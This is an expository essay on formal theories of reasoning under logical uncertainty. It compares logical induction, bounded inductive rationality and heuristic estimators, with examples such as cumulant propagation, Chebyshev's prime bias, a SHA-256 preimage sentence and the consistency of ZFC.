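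The estimator is meant to have six properties. The estimate of a constant should be that constant. Estimates should be linear, so the estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its estimate by the same constant. If one of the arguments is a proof that X is at least 0, the estimate of X should be at least 0 whatever other arguments are present (respect for proofs). Repeating or reordering arguments should not change the estimate. Adding irrelevant arguments should not change it either. When no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of X × Y should be the product of their estimates. The last two properties are still informal, because nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant or when it relates two quantities.

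These requirements apply to each estimate. Linearity, for example, would make the estimates for φ and ¬φ add up to 1 for every list of arguments, whereas logical induction guarantees this for its prices only in the limit.

No known estimator has all six properties, and simple attempts fail. One such attempt takes the midpoint between the best lower and upper bounds that the arguments prove. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions too complicated to analyse. Exactly one of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) is 1, so their sum is 1, but the estimator gives each of them 1/2, and these estimates add up to 2.

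The best attempt in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* is a method called cumulant propagation. It tracks averages, covariances (which measure how two quantities vary together) and their higher-order analogues, and sets any that the arguments don't cover to zero. According to the paper, it meets every requirement except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9. If no argument covers the covariance of X with Z, the method sets it to 0. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, but the average of a square cannot be negative.

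Rounding −1.2 up to 0 would discard information and break linearity. A better repair is to guess 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing covariance, which gives an estimate of 0.42. This repair is computationally feasible for pairs of quantities, but the paper identifies no repair for relations among larger groups that avoids an exponential slowdown.

An estimator cannot guarantee that every valid argument will bring its estimate closer to the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1 and nothing else is known about them, so the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who picks arguments in order to mislead will usually succeed, so an estimator is vulnerable to selected evidence in much the same way as the priors that Demski showed to be trollable.

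An estimator also can't become fully confident of every true sentence. One counterexample is a sentence that refers to the estimator's own eventual confidence in it, by an argument similar to the one that rules out computable waiting times. The hope is instead for soundness, meaning that no set of arguments can permanently drive the estimate for a true sentence to 0. This is a conjecture about an estimator that nobody has built, and it would mean that no true general claim holds by coincidence.

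The best evidence for this view is historical. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 more often than 1. Mathematicians still have no unconditional proof, but they now have a convincing heuristic explanation. Hilton, a later collaborator, uses the same example to argue that the reason for an apparent coincidence need not be a proof.

### Later work on estimators

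Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add the further requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, suppose it is estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, each has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and proofs of all twenty digits bring it to the exact answer, 78. Before seeing the first proof, the estimator should expect its next estimate to be 90, because if it expected a higher one, it should already have raised its current estimate.

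Logical inductors already have a version of this property, because today's price comes to match the expected later price. For estimators it is only a goal, and an estimator could meet it trivially by treating questions about its own output as a special case. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore also consider requiring that an estimator's actual errors, over some specified range of problems, average zero and are uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. For one test problem, the average product of several normally distributed variables, they prove that computing a linear estimator of this kind is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logic puzzle. Approximate versions are feasible under some assumptions. *Research update*, a summary of the same work, says of the 2022 question that "we left the question open".

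The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote the 2022 paper, has since narrowed its aim to understanding what neural networks do, including how often they fail in rare ways. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* describes the current goal as producing estimates that are certifiably at least as accurate as sampling. The center reports fairly general methods that are competitive with sampling for estimating averages of random products.

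Sampling is a useful benchmark because its error is known for a given amount of work. For example, ten thousand random trials of an event with probability one half give an error of about 0.005. The logical induction criterion doesn't allow such a comparison. But sampling requires many cases to draw from, and the twin prime conjecture is a single sentence. The newer results therefore don't provide the kind of single-sentence estimate that made the 2022 proposal attractive.

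### The frameworks on the same points

| | Logical induction | Bounded inductive rationality | Heuristic estimators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning at a finite time | none from the criterion | none from the criterion | a best guess from the arguments so far |
| Conditioning | on sentences the base theory doesn't refute | none; the agent tests actions | on arguments, not sentences |
| Starting opinions | weights on a list of traders | allowances for a list of hypotheses | independence until an argument shows otherwise |
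| Existence | proved, by LIA | proved, by an auction | open |

The estimators' advantage is clearest on single sentences. One example is the sentence "some 256-bit input makes SHA-256 output all zeros", where SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits. If each of the 2^256 inputs has an independent 2^(-256) chance of doing so, the sentence is true with a probability of about 63 per cent. The logical induction criterion allows any probability for this sentence on any day before the deductive process settles it. An estimator that uses the independence argument should return about 0.63 at once, and anyone who disagrees has to say which independence assumption fails.

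That comes closer to giving reasons for a prior than anything in the other two frameworks, but it does not settle the hardest case, the consistency of ZFC. If each of the infinitely many possible proofs in ZFC has some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, then ZFC is almost surely inconsistent. Christiano and colleagues think some argument about the structure of the axioms should override this default. They sketch two candidates but consider it premature to judge either.

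Conditioning also works less well for estimators than for logical inductors in one respect. If an estimator gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1, then every probability conditional on the conjecture being false is 0/0, which is undefined. Non-dogmatism protects a logical inductor from this problem until a sentence is refuted. Christiano and colleagues consider non-dogmatism reasonable but doubt that it is a fundamental principle, because it ensures that an estimator is sound without explaining anything.

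An estimator also depends on someone else to find the arguments, so its estimates can be only as good as the arguments it is given. A logical inductor needs only a supply of theorems. The theory of choice covers learning from rewards without outside help, but it doesn't determine what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, because no action makes the theorem false.

The BRIA criterion shares another weakness with the original logical induction criterion. It applies to an agent's performance on a single series of problems, so someone who knows the series in advance can build an agent to fit it. Demski's universal criterion would have an obvious counterpart for BRIAs, which the auction would meet because it works for any series.

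### What a defender could reply

As of October 2026, no defender of logical induction appears to have published a reply to either proposal. The strongest objection to the theory of choice is the missing coherence, which its own paper raises. Oesterheld and colleagues also conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor plus pseudorandom choices. They reject this as a definition of rationality because they don't think a theory should require agents to randomise, but if the conjecture is right, the two theories are more closely related than they appear.

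A defender of logical induction can argue that a logical inductor could learn to use heuristic estimators, and that the theory explains how a reasoner comes to trust them. "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" (2022) concedes that logical inductors would not accept the heuristic argument for the twin prime conjecture on sight, but would learn to trust such arguments after seeing them predict well. A trader can run any fast estimator and bet on its output. If the estimates are more accurate than market prices on a series of claims that the deductive process keeps settling, the trader profits until the prices are as accurate.

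Christiano and colleagues accept this description. They say that people have likewise noticed that a kind of reasoning works, and that their own goal is to learn what the reasoning is. The reply is also weakest where an estimator would help most. For example, if the claims "there is a twin prime pair between 10^n and 2 × 10^n" are all true, provability induction brings their prices to 1 with or without the argument. The argument can only make this happen sooner, and the criterion does not specify how soon. The twin prime conjecture itself pays a trader nothing until someone proves or refutes it, so a record of good predictions elsewhere puts no definite limit on its price.
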